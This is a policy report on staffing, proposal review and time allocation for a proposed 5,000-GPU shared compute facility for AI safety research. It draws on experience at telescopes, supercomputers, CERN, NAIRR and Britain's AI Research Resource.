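Stronger projects may attract staff co-authors, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Facility scientists have limited time and would rather spend it on unusual proposals than routine ones, so a project may already be novel before a staff scientist joins it. Matching similar papers doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers and staff can see originality that a database doesn't record. When Zhang and colleagues compared papers from the same facility, the overall gap became statistically weak, but the gap for shared leadership remained.

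The study also can't show what visitors would achieve with no help, because staff support many teams whose papers have no staff co-author. The 1.4 percentage points are at most the extra value of a partnership over ordinary support.

Silva, Schulz and Noyons (2019), in *Co-authorship networks and research impact in large research facilities*, found no citation advantage for papers from the Swiss Light Source, PSI's X-ray source, that had a PSI author. They compared 1,476 papers that had a PSI author with 2,320 that had none, all published between 2007 and 2015. Papers with PSI authors received 1.83 times as many citations as expected for their field and age, and the others received 1.90 times as many. Of the papers with PSI authors, 20% were among the most-cited 10%, compared with 24% of the others.

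This is consistent with the result on novelty, since the XSEDE researchers who moved to newer topics also lost citations. The papers with PSI authors include projects that staff ran for themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of helping visitors. The evidence on citations also conflicts, because *Scientific tools and Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which mainly compares facility papers with other papers by the same senior authors, cites earlier studies in which teams with staff co-authors had more impact.

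The evidence supports hiring some facility scientists and assigning them first to teams that are new to large machines, but it is too weak to justify assigning one to every project.

### A national programme that hired its staff later

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) provided computing for more than two years before it had a permanent operations centre. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The partners donated computing, data, models and software. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia supplied computing, and Anthropic and OpenAI provided access to their models. Public supercomputers supplied much of the remaining computing, and their existing support services helped users.

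The pilot connected about 400 teams in its first 18 months. After two and a half years the total was about 900, including educators (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The monthly rate had nearly doubled, from 22 new teams to 42. NSF counts over 800 research projects. By January 2026 an ordinary request took six to eight weeks to process, though the pilot had added a two-week route for small projects.

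In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with TACC, to set up an operations centre. The centre will build a single website for finding and requesting resources, coordinate the organisations that supply them, train users and answer their questions. It will also run a forum where users elect their own board and report problems.

NSF bars the centre from using the award for its own research, for buying or running the main computers, or for holding competitions to choose suppliers. The centre's director must spend more than half their working time on the job. NSF will review performance after two years and may renew the award for another five years.

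These limits keep the centre from favouring its own hardware or projects. But they also leave little room for facility scientists to co-lead projects, an arrangement that Zhang and colleagues found was associated with more novelty among experienced users.

If the whole award went on salaries at $240,000 a person, it would pay for 29 people. The award's staff don't replace those at each computing centre, who still look after their own machines and users. A donor who gave credits to hundreds of safety groups might therefore need a small version of this centre. A few dozen grants are manageable without one, but somebody has to help when a group has credits but can't get its experiment to run.

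### Two staffing plans for 5,000 GPUs

The low plan below keeps the 25 people in the budget. The high plan uses CSCS's ratio of staff to GPUs.

| Job | Low plan | High plan |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, storage and network engineers | 9 | 14 |
| Security and accounts | 3 | 5 |
| User support and training | 4 | 9 |
| Software and data | 2 | 7 |
| Facility scientists | 4 | 25 |
| Review administration | 1 | 2 |
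| Management and finance | 2 | 3 |
| **Total staff** | **25** | **65** |
| **Cost per year** | **$6.0M** | **$15.6M** |
| **Cost over five years** | **$30M** | **$78M** |

With 350 users, the low plan has 7 staff per 100 users and the high plan has 19, close to CERN's 20. The low plan is thinly staffed. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least five people, which leaves at most four engineers for everything else. The four people in user support can answer questions on weekdays but can't also teach many courses.

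The high plan raises the five-year total from $675 million to $723 million. The extra $48 million could instead buy and run about 360 more GPUs, making the machine 7% larger. The extra staff are worth hiring if they increase the machine's useful work by more than 7%, for example by raising utilisation from 60% to 65% or by preventing runs that produce nothing.

Higher salaries could change this calculation. CSCS spends about CHF 156,000 per employee, which is well under $240,000 at recent exchange rates, but it doesn't have to hire 25 people whom AI companies also want. If each facility scientist cost $500,000, the high plan would cost $22.1 million a year, and the extra staff would need to increase the machine's useful work by 12% to justify their cost.

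### Whether safety researchers need this much help

A shared compute facility for AI safety would probably need fewer staff per user than an X-ray beamline. A chemist visiting a beamline has a couple of days on an instrument with few equivalents, and may bring a sample that is hard to replace. Safety researchers write code every day, and much of the software they would use on a shared cluster also runs on university servers and commercial clouds. If a job fails, they can usually run it again the next day.

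The argument is weaker for large jobs. A program that works on a typical academic's four GPUs often fails or slows down on 256. Even researchers who know AI well are newcomers at that scale, in the sense that mattered in the facilities study. The case for facility scientists depends on how much of the machine goes to large jobs. If most users run small experiments, the low plan is probably enough.

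AI agents can take over much of the support work. *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* describes an AI system at US research facilities that turns imaging data into usable results in under 15 minutes, work that used to take days. In one plant study, software took about eight minutes to label images that would have taken a person roughly a month. Cluster support should be easier to automate than beamline work because much of it is reading error messages and changing code. ACCESS already offers a bot that answers questions.

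People will still have to do some of the work. An agent can't replace a failed cable, and it would be reckless to give an agent administrator rights on a machine that stores deliberately deceptive models. Agents also create more work for staff when researchers use them to launch experiments. An agent that resubmits a broken job all night can waste more GPU time than a confused student would in a month.

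The editorial *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* also warns that expertise is gradually being lost. The scientists who understood the instruments in depth are retiring, and their successors are learning to use AI systems that contain that knowledge, without acquiring it themselves. A cluster run mostly by agents would need to keep a few engineers who can still diagnose faults that the agents get wrong.

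The facility would compete with safety research for some of its staff. Most of the 65 jobs suit people from university computing centres and cloud companies, who wouldn't otherwise work on AI safety. But the best candidates for the 25 facility scientist jobs are the research engineers whom safety groups are trying to hire. By the earlier estimate, the cluster would add as much output as 100 to 175 extra researchers. If all 25 scientists came from safety groups and stopped doing research, the field would lose 14% to 25% of that gain. With the four facility scientists in the low plan, the loss would be 2% to 4%.

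CERN's staffing suggests two ways to reduce the loss. About 35% of its staff are on limited-term contracts, and a cluster could likewise borrow engineers from safety groups for two years and return them with experience of large machines. CERN also has nearly one fellow or graduate for every two staff. The cluster could train people finishing AI safety fellowships in user support, though supervising them would take up senior staff's scarce time.

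The funder could reasonably start with the low plan plus ten more facility scientists, for a total of 35 people at $8.4 million a year. It could then hire more if the machine's records showed that users were struggling.

### How understaffing shows

Unused allocations are the easiest sign of understaffing to spot. If teams couldn't get started and a tenth of the machine's yearly GPU-hours went unused as a result, the facility would lose 3.5 million GPU-hours, worth $13.5 million. The high staffing plan costs only $9.6 million a year more than the low one. The loss would be smaller if the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next, reassigned the time to other teams. Teams also leave time unused because they asked for too much or changed their plans, so staff should contact any team that hasn't run a job within two weeks and ask why.

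Repeated failed runs are harder to see, because a GPU running a broken experiment looks busy. Staff can count the GPU-hours used by jobs that crash and how often a team resubmits the same job without changing it. Failure is normal in research, so it is useful to compare teams doing similar work. If teams that worked with a facility scientist lose far fewer hours to crashes than teams that didn't, the facility probably needs more facility scientists.

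An understaffed facility can still have full machines and satisfied users, because only the groups that need no help keep applying. Heavy use by a few institutions doesn't prove that this is happening. EPFL and ETH Zurich used 49% of the time in CSCS's programme for outside researchers in 2025, but they are Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and have many scientists who need supercomputers. A better test is to ask applicants how many GPUs they have used at once before. If nearly everyone who finishes a project had already run jobs on 100 or more, while newcomers are granted time and then drop out, the facility is short of support staff even if every GPU is busy.

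## Reviewing requests for time

Both staffing plans for the 5,000-GPU machine include one or two people to administer reviews. They would collect applications and chase late reports, but other researchers would have to judge the science. Most large telescopes work this way, and astronomers have studied their own review systems closely. The James Webb Space Telescope has a careful review system, but demand is growing fast enough to strain it.

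### One round at the Webb telescope

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Webb's science operations, opened the telescope's fifth yearly call for proposals, Cycle 5, on 1 August 2025. Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals by the mid-October deadline, or soon after it for teams with extensions. STScI disqualified 75, mostly for exceeding the page limit, changing the template's fonts or margins, or revealing who was on the team. The other 2,855 requested 99,782 hours of observing when about 8,000 were available, according to *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026).

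About 550 astronomers reviewed the proposals, and the size of a request determined who read it. For requests of up to 20 hours, 322 external reviewers graded proposals alone, and STScI ranked the proposals without a meeting. Requests for 20 to 130 hours went to 18 discussion panels. Their members submitted preliminary grades by 9 January 2026, then met online for four days in early February to discuss and regrade only the top 30% to 35%. Two executive committees met in person the following week to do the same for the largest requests. Panels at the European Southern Observatory (ESO) have similarly dropped the bottom 30% of requests before meeting, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020).

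Each Webb panel received hours to allocate in proportion to the time applicants had requested from it. It ranked enough proposals to fill twice those hours, which left a reserve, and looked for pairs that would produce nearly the same science. STScI's director received the recommendations on 5 March and announced the 254 winners on 13 March. Observing began on 1 July, eight and a half months after the original deadline.

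Only 8.9% of proposals for time on Webb succeeded. De Becker (2026), in *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*, estimates that 80% to 90% of proposals to big telescopes are good or very good, a few per cent are weak and about as many are excellent. If that holds for Webb, the panels could remove the weak proposals with some confidence but then had to reject most of the good ones. De Becker thinks some reviewers respond by looking for reasons to reject. He also notes that observatories like high oversubscription because they can show it to funders as proof of demand. The managers of a GPU cluster would have the same incentive to encourage applications they can't accept.

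The slides in STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) show that 18 of the 215 proposals panel members sent to other panels succeeded (8%), compared with 7 of the 28 sent to their own panels (25%). If those 28 had ordinary odds, at least 7 would succeed only about one time in a hundred. Panels may favour their colleagues, or the people STScI chooses as experts on a topic may write the best proposals about it.

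Demand rose again in the next round, Cycle 6. The call closed on 1 October 2026 and drew 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, with 7,700 available, according to STScI's *JWST Observer News*. The earlier figures in the table come from STScI's *JWST Cycle 1 General Observer Submission Statistics* (2020) and *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024).

| Round | Deadline | Proposals | Hours requested | Oversubscription |
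|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 2020 | 1,173 | 24,500 | 4 |
| Cycle 3 | 2023 | 1,931 | no figure | about 9 |
| Cycle 4 | 2024 | 2,377 | 78,000 | about 9 |
| Cycle 5 | 2025 | 2,930 | 99,782 | 12.5 |
| Cycle 6 | 2026 | 3,639 | 138,460 | 18 |

The number of reviewers hasn't kept up. Over 600 people reviewed for Cycle 4 and about 550 for Cycle 5. In December 2025 the telescope's users committee heard options for scaling up the review process (Cowing, 2026, *JWST Users Committee Meeting*).

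### Replacing panels with the applicants themselves

ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, had the same problem earlier. By 2019 it needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, and a typical panel had to judge about 100 proposals. In 2021 it moved most proposals from panels to distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Each team names one member to rank ten proposals from best to worst and comment on each. If that member doesn't submit the reviews, ALMA rejects the team's proposal. Ten reviewers rank each proposal, and ALMA combines their rankings into the final order.

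Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared the two systems in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from 13 rounds. They aren't neutral, since both work for the observatory and Carpenter introduced the new system, but few fields have a dataset this large. The broad patterns barely changed. Teams from North America and Europe ranked above average under both systems, first-time applicants ranked below average, and men and women did about equally well. The top 15% of proposals covered 87% of the observatory's subject keywords under either system.

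Individual reviewers disagreed widely. Under distributed review, 26% of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst possible rank from another. If all ten reviewers ranked at random, the figure would be about 41%. Two reviewers who had read the same pair of proposals agreed on which was better 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Before they met, panel members disagreed about as much as distributed reviewers did. Carpenter and Corvillón used the panels' old grades to simulate rankings in sets of ten. The scatter in a proposal's ranks was 2.59 places for panel members before discussion and 2.40 after, compared with 2.63 under distributed review. Discussion also raised agreement on pairs to between 63% and 71%. But discussion can raise agreement without improving accuracy, since a persuasive member can talk the others into a mistake. Earlier studies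 also found that separate panels often reach different decisions on the same proposals.

In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to rate other reviewers' comments without showing them the author or the rank. They rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. Students' comments scored about as well as senior researchers'. With ten reviews per proposal, a team has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one low-quality review (1 − 0.9^10). This may partly explain applicants' complaints. In *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (Physics Today, 2024), an astronomer said she had yet to meet anyone who thought distributed review was great.

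ALMA began hiding applicants' names from all reviewers when it dropped panels, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. The most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage, and their decline began in 2019, when ALMA shuffled the names on proposals but still used panels. Hiding names is therefore a more likely cause than dropping panels. The study also doesn't test whether either system chose the proposals that led to the best science.

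A funder can reasonably expect distributed review to rank proposals about as well as a panel does before it meets, but it doesn't obviously save work. ALMA now collects about 16,000 reviews a round, up from 10,702 in the last full round of panels, although nobody has to travel and no reviewer has to read 100 proposals.

### Hiding the applicants' names

Dual-anonymous review, in which neither applicants nor reviewers know each other's names, began at the Hubble Space Telescope in 2018. Physics Today reported that gender bias at Hubble then fell from about 5% to around 1%, which presumably refers to the gap between men's and women's success rates. Harvard Kennedy School's *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* describes a study by Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk of 15,545 applicants over 16 rounds. While reviewers could see the names, women were significantly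 less likely than men to win time, and male reviewers rated women's proposals lower than men's. Once reviewers could no longer see the names, that difference in ratings disappeared and women's success rate rose.

Johnson and Kirk compared each reviewer's ratings across several proposals, so differences in how harshly reviewers grade can't explain the result. But they had to compare earlier rounds with later ones, and other things may have changed in between. The size of the effect probably also depends on the field. ALMA's rankings showed no measurable difference between men and women even when reviewers could see applicants' names.

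Dual-anonymous review may also have helped students. Physics Today reported that they led 12% of successful Webb proposals in 2023, compared with 1–2% before dual-anonymous review. Webb has used this system since its first round, so the earlier figure presumably comes from Hubble, which makes the comparison rough.

Hiding names doesn't remove every advantage. Williams, in *An update to Allocating Time on Scientific Platforms in Outer Space*, ran regressions on 1,208 Webb programmes from the first five rounds. An earlier version, covering three rounds, had found evidence of progress in reducing bias by gender, institution and country. Over five rounds, programmes with an American leader or a leader who had used Webb before received more time. In both versions, larger teams and teams that gave up exclusive use of their data also received more time.

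Astronomers submitted far more than 1,208 proposals over those rounds, so the regressions must cover only the winners. They can explain why some winners got more hours than others, but not who won. In Cycle 5, Americans led 57% of the proposals and 60% of the winners, a success rate of 9.3% against 8.3% for everyone else. Experienced teams may also get more hours because they know how to plan a larger programme, which reviewers can see without knowing any names.

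### What a round costs in researchers' time

von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their grant proposals. On average the lead researcher spent 116 hours on a proposal and the other investigators together spent 55, a total of 171. Telescope proposals are probably shorter work. *How to write competitive proposals and job applications* (2025) lists some of them among the applications that are quick to produce. A quarter of the survey's figure, about 43 hours, is a plausible lower estimate.

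The 2,855 Webb proposals would have taken about 488,000 hours, or 244 years of full-time work, at 171 hours each, and 61 years at 43 hours each. If each of the 550 reviewers spent 60 hours, reviewing took another 17 years. Astronomers would then have spent between 19 and 65 hours on applications and reviews for every hour of observing that STScI gave out.

If an hour of a researcher's time costs $120 (the $240,000 salary cost from the staffing plans, spread over 2,000 hours), the competition for telescope time costs between $2,300 and $7,800 per observing hour. Operating Webb costs more, at about $172 million a year, or $21,500 per observing hour, and that excludes the $8.8 billion spent developing it.

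GPU time is much cheaper, so a careful competition can easily cost more than the prize. The cost of choosing one winner is:

Selection cost per award = applications per award × hours per application × cost of an hour

Suppose safety groups wrote applications as long as the grant proposals in the survey, and three reviewers spent two hours on each. Each application would take 177 hours to write and review. With three applications for every award, that would cost $63,720 per award, enough to buy 16,600 GPU-hours at $3.85 each. The table compares this with a short form that takes eight hours to write and two to review.

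| Applications per award | Award that costs as much as choosing its winner, long application | The same, short form |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,600 GPU-hours | 900 GPU-hours |
| 12 | 66,200 GPU-hours | 3,700 GPU-hours |
| 18 | 99,300 GPU-hours | 5,600 GPU-hours |

If shared compute were as competitive as Webb is now, long applications would cost more than the GPU time for any award below about 100,000 GPU-hours. An award of that size could run 256 GPUs for 16 days, which many safety groups would consider a large project.

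*Impact of Declining Proposal Success Rates on Scientific Productivity* (2015) makes a similar calculation in papers instead of dollars. Writing an astronomy grant proposal takes time in which researchers would otherwise have written 0.41 to 0.48 papers, and a successful grant leads to about 7.9 papers. If fewer than about 6% of proposals succeed, the field loses more papers than it gains. If Webb again accepted 254 proposals in Cycle 6, 7% would succeed, though the threshold for telescope time is probably lower because the proposals take less work.

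These sums count every hour spent on a rejected proposal as wasted, but researchers in the survey thought writing proposals helped their thinking a little, and teams can improve and resubmit rejected proposals. However, von Hippel and von Hippel found no relationship between the hours spent on a proposal and its success, so shortening the forms may do little harm.

Repeated rejection also drives people away. When 20% of proposals succeed, about half of the researchers who apply once a year will win nothing in three years (0.8^3 = 0.51). The odds are worse for researchers without a recent grant. In the survey, 1 of 15 won a grant in 2012, compared with 17 of 35 researchers who had a recent one. AI safety already has too few senior researchers, and if a cluster rejected most of them several times, they would learn to stop applying.

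### When AI writes the proposals

Writing a proposal used to take enough work to discourage people with only a weak idea. AI tools remove much of that work, but reviewers who aren't allowed to use them still need as long as before to read each proposal. Applicants also have more reason to submit a second and third proposal.

The evidence that AI has already changed telescope applications is mixed. The number of Webb proposals grew by 23% in both Cycle 4 and Cycle 5 and by 24% in Cycle 6, with no visible jump as the tools improved. Growth in the hours requested did speed up, from 28% to 39%. At ALMA, which lets applicants use AI, the number of proposals fell slightly, from 1,654 in 2024 to 1,595 in 2025. ALMA requires every team to review ten other proposals, which may discourage weak submissions, but its numbers had stopped growing before that rule began.

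Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warned applicants that Webb's selection is not a lottery and that submitting more proposals does not improve their odds. They noted, as an anecdote, that the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted. In that round, STScI gave five warnings for misusing AI and disqualified nobody. This is weak evidence of how many teams used AI, since undisclosed use is hard to detect.

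The Cycle 6 rules in STScI's *JWST Key Policies* allow teams to write proposals with AI but require them to name the program and explain how they used it. STScI disqualifies proposals from teams that hide their use of AI or cite references that don't exist. It can also reject nearly identical proposals from nearly the same team. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools, because that would breach confidentiality.

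The US National Institutes of Health went further, limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year and refusing those that AI has substantially developed, according to Almeida (2026), in *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*. One researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. A ban on AI writing would make little sense for AI safety researchers, who use AI agents all day and could easily break the rule. A limit on the number of applications would be easier to enforce.

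### Limits, lotteries and AI screening

Machine-learning conferences, where many safety researchers publish, face a larger version of the problem. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, received 30,709 papers in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2021. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, assuming two hours per review. NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each time the second rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters.

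Arbuzov and colleagues simulated several remedies in a model fitted to those two experiments. Another conference has adopted a rule for 2027 that restricts authors who have never published at a major conference. In the model, this rule saved only about 4% of reviewing hours, and newcomers led 76% of the papers it blocked, although they made up 29% of authors. Limiting each lead author to their two best papers saved 24% of the hours but kept out about 6% of the strongest papers.

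The preferred alternative starts with an AI check that sends back papers with basic errors. Authors then rank short summaries of one another's papers, and only the finalists get full reviews. In the simulation, this took a little over half the hours and accepted 95.5% of the papers that ranked between the top 3% and top 10%, up from 74%. The gain depends on untested assumptions, especially that authors can judge ten summaries in an hour about as reliably as reviewers now judge a full paper. The model also counts any preference that all reviewers share as quality, whether or not they are right.

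AI reviewers are harder to assess than the published accuracy figures suggest. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2025) describes a system that identified accepted Hubble proposals with 87% accuracy. Hubble's rejected proposals are secret, so the researchers made substitutes by taking accepted abstracts, deleting and shuffling sentences, and replacing numbers with vague words. The system therefore only had to tell intact text from damaged text, and AI-written proposals are nearly always intact. Much stronger models have come out since, but a funder would still need a better test before relying on one to judge merit.

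A lottery can decide between proposals that reviewers can't separate. In the Physics Today article, the consultant Alison Hatt recommends that facilities accept the best proposals, reject the worst, and choose among the rest at random. No facility she had interviewed was doing this in 2024, though several were considering it. De Becker's estimate that most proposals are good and ALMA's wide scatter support the idea. But a lottery rewards people who submit many proposals, so it needs a limit on entries.

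### How well this fits AI safety

At ALMA, each reviewer ranks ten of about 1,600 proposals, so ranking a rival low does almost nothing for the reviewer's own team. A monthly round on a safety cluster might attract 60 applications, so a reviewer who ranked ten would be judging a sixth of the competition and would probably know several of the teams.

The operators can remove most of the incentive to cheat by splitting the applications at random into two halves, each with its own share of the hours. Each team would review only applications from the other half, so a harsh mark could never free up time for the team's own project. Two friends could still agree to praise each other's applications, but they couldn't choose which ones they review.

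The facility also needs a narrow definition of a conflict of interest. So much of the field depends on a few funders that barring reviewers who share a funder with the applicant would exclude nearly everybody. Barring those who share an employer or a current project with the applicant, or who have written a paper with them in the past two years, should leave enough reviewers. Researchers at AI companies could also review proposals, except those to test their own employer's models.

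Hiding applicants' names will work less well than it did at Hubble, because reviewers will often recognise a team from its method. It still takes little effort and may help newcomers. But staff need to know who will handle a deliberately deceptive model, so they should check identities and security after the reviewers have ranked the proposals.

Speed is a bigger problem. If the cluster's first jobs ran eight and a half months after the application deadline, as Webb's first observations do, many teams would start work on a question someone had already answered, or on a model nobody used any more. Distributed review can be fast because nobody has to arrange a meeting. Carpenter and Corvillón note that the Gemini telescopes already use a version of it for their fast-turnaround proposals. Awards should also be more flexible than they are in astronomy. A team should win time to answer a stated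 question and be free to change its experiments without reapplying, as long as the security needs stay the same.

Safety researchers disagree more than astronomers do about which questions matter. Averaging more reviews wouldn't solve that, because it would only measure the field's current taste more precisely, and that taste may be wrong. ALMA ranks proposals within broad subject categories, which prevents a popular subject from taking all the telescope time, and a safety cluster could do the same. It should set each category's share in advance, because Webb's method of giving panels more hours when applicants request more would encourage everyone to ask for too much.

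### A design for the 5,000-GPU machine

The review should take more effort as the request grows.

| GPU-hours requested | Who decides | Application | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 per team each quarter | Staff | Half a page | 2 days |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Other applicants, then a partial lottery | Two pages and results from a trial run | 2 weeks |
| Over 1 million | A panel of eight people with no application in that round | Ten pages and results from a trial run | 6 weeks |

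Staff would check small requests only for eligibility, feasibility and security. If 100 teams each used their full amount, they would take 4 million GPU-hours a year, or 11% of the supply. Small awards would also let newcomers produce the trial results that larger applications require. A working experiment on eight GPUs is better evidence of a serious project than two pages of fluent text, which anyone can now produce in a few minutes.

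For medium requests, each team could submit one application a month and would review five others, with a penalty like ALMA's for not reviewing. Students and recent fellows should be allowed to review, because the field has thousands of new entrants and few senior people, and their comments at ALMA were as good as senior researchers'. Staff could match reviewers to topics with simple software. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026) compared methods on an ESO round with 435 proposals and 379 reviewers, and older text-matching statistics identified the experts more reliably than generative AI did.

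Of 60 applications, the facility might accept the top 10, reject the bottom 20, and choose another 10 by lottery from the 30 in between. It should also reserve a little time for proposals that some reviewers ranked first and others last, because AI safety has no agreed theory, which is a good reason to support a few ideas that divide the field. ALMA's director can award up to 5% of its time through a separate route, according to slides from NAOJ (2025), Japan's national observatory. A similar share would be enough here.

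AI could do the technical checks. The cluster can run an open-weight model on its own GPUs, so proposals would stay on the cluster and STScI's confidentiality objection wouldn't apply. The model could test whether the code runs, estimate the GPU-hours a project needs, and flag near-duplicate applications. A person should still make any decision to reject an application.

If writing takes eight hours and each review takes 45 minutes, 60 applications a month would use about 8,500 hours a year. That is the full-time work of just over four researchers and would cost $1 million, under 1% of the machine's yearly cost. If each application took 171 hours, the year's 720 applications would take the full-time work of 62 researchers, almost a fifth of the 350 expected users.

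A review panel is worth its cost for requests over 1 million GPU-hours. Eight reviewers working for three days cost about $23,000, while the smallest of these awards is worth $3.85 million. Reviewers who discuss a request also catch misunderstandings that they miss when working alone.

### How to tell whether the review is failing

The facility should repeat the NeurIPS experiment by sending a fifth of its medium applications to a second set of reviewers. In a year that would be 144 applications, of which the first set would place 48 in the top third. If reviews were random, the second set would also place about 16 of those in its top third. If reviews were as repeatable as those at NeurIPS, the overlap would be at least 24. An overlap near 16 would mean that the reviewers can't tell the applications apart. The facility should then stop asking them to rank applications and instead draw the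 winners at random from all those that pass the technical checks.

Staff should also publish how often panel members' own groups win time, as STScI does, and compare that rate with everyone else's over several rounds. A gap as large as 25% versus 8% would be a reason to add more reviewers from outside AI safety.

Other warning signs concern the applicants. If fewer than one in five applications succeeds, or if teams stop applying after two rejections, the competition is driving people out of the field as well as taking up their time. If most teams submit the maximum number of applications every month, applying has become too easy, and the facility could require a longer trial run first. The facility should ask each applicant how many hours the application took, because even a two-page form can take a month to complete once people believe that polished applications win.

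The lottery provides the most useful test because chance decides which of the middle 30 applications win. Comparing the winners with the losers can later show whether the time made a difference, and comparing the winners with the top 10 will show whether the reviewers' favourites did any better. If the favourites haven't done better after two years, the facility could widen the lottery and cut the number of reviews.

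## Dividing machine time between large, small and urgent work

The review design for the 5,000-GPU machine sorts requests by size, but the operators still have to decide how many GPU-hours to allot to each size. The machine's 35 million GPU-hours a year are enough for 25 awards of 1.4 million, the most a project can request on Britain's public AI supercomputers, or for 3,500 awards of 10,000. Each large award therefore uses as much time as 140 small ones.

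Facilities set a share of machine time for each kind of work in advance, and reviewers compare projects only with others of the same kind. If reviewers ranked every request on one list, they would have no good way to weigh large requests against small ones, and the small ones would probably lose. A team asking for 1.4 million GPU-hours usually has earlier results and can say what it will produce, while a team asking for 10,000 often wants to find out whether an idea works at all. Urgent requests wouldn't be on the list, because nobody would have known about them when the reviewers met.

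### How the US Department of Energy divides its supercomputers

The department runs two of the world's largest supercomputers for open research, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Argonne also has a smaller machine, Polaris. Three programmes award time on them, in the proportions given by INCITE (2024), the largest of the three:

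| Programme | Share | Awards start | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60% | Every January | Very large projects in any science |
| ALCC | 30% | Every July | Risky projects that serve the department's mission |
| Director's reserve | 10% | At any time | Trial runs, preparation and the laboratories' own priorities |

INCITE stands for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment, and ALCC for the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge. ASCR is the Department of Energy's office for computing research. The shares can change. ALCC now gets between 10% and 30% of each machine, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*. Parete-Koon (2021) reported that in 2020 ALCC had 20% of Summit, Oak Ridge's previous flagship, and that up to 10% went to teams preparing software for Frontier.

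The programmes count time in node-hours. A node is one of the computers that make up the machine, and each node on Frontier has four GPUs. For 2026, INCITE gave time to 75 of the 143 projects that applied, including 14 in a track for researchers within ten years of their doctorate (INCITE, 2025). Applicants had asked for more than 141 million node-hours. ALCC expects to have 37 million on the same three machines in 2026–27. If that is 30% of the total, INCITE's 60% share is about 74 million a year, and its applicants asked for about 1.9 times the time available, compared with 18 times at the Webb telescope.

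INCITE expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per project on Frontier or Aurora. Some projects get more in total. One nuclear physics project received 1 million on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, according to INCITE (2026). Two million node-hours on Frontier is 8 million GPU-hours, or 23% of what a 5,000-GPU safety cluster supplies in a year, so such a cluster can't copy these award sizes.

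A shared AI safety facility could copy INCITE's rule, which is that projects must be impossible or unproductive without such a large supercomputer. Staff at both host laboratories check how efficiently a team's software runs as it uses more nodes, and a team with good science but unready software may get machine time from the director's share to prepare it. ALCC sets a maximum request size and may decline larger requests without reviewing them. In practice the two programmes overlap. The Department of Energy (2025) gave 56 ALCC projects over 38 million node-hours in July 2025, an average of about 680,000 each, which is within INCITE's expected range.

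Operators of a safety cluster should ask both how many GPU-hours a project needs and how many GPUs it must use at once, because GPU-hours alone are a poor test of whether it needs a large machine. Training 2,000 small models on eight GPUs each can use as many GPU-hours as training one model on 1,000 GPUs, but only the single model needs 1,000 connected GPUs at the same time.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

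Britain's national system for AI researchers is closer in size to the 5,000-GPU machine. Its main computer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs. Its partner at Cambridge is Zenith, which took over from an older machine, Dawn, in October 2026. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes for applicants:

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
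|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers at any UK organisation | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Anyone whose project fits the priority subjects | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

The Gateway route is meant for newcomers and trial runs. A staff member reviews each application lightly, and successful teams should get access about a month after applying, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the government's research funding agency. A team that uses over 90% of its award can ask for another 50%, for a maximum of 15,000 GPU-hours. An academic who needs 30,000 GPU-hours has no obvious route, because the next one starts at 50,000.

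AI Open Access had about 8 million GPU-hours to allocate in the round that closed in July 2026, so six of the largest requests would have exceeded the total. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) lists engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery as priority subjects, but not AI safety. None of the three routes sets time aside for safety. A safety researcher could still argue that a project belongs under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms, and the Gateway route's examples include making algorithms resistant to attack.

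The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised dedicated access for the AI Security Institute, which does the government's own safety research, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. It left each to decide how to use its time, but didn't specify what percentage either would get. The trade association techUK noted that the plan needed more detail. Companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit can get up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The AI Security Institute has worked with Geodesic Research on whether science fiction can make AI misaligned, as described in the university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

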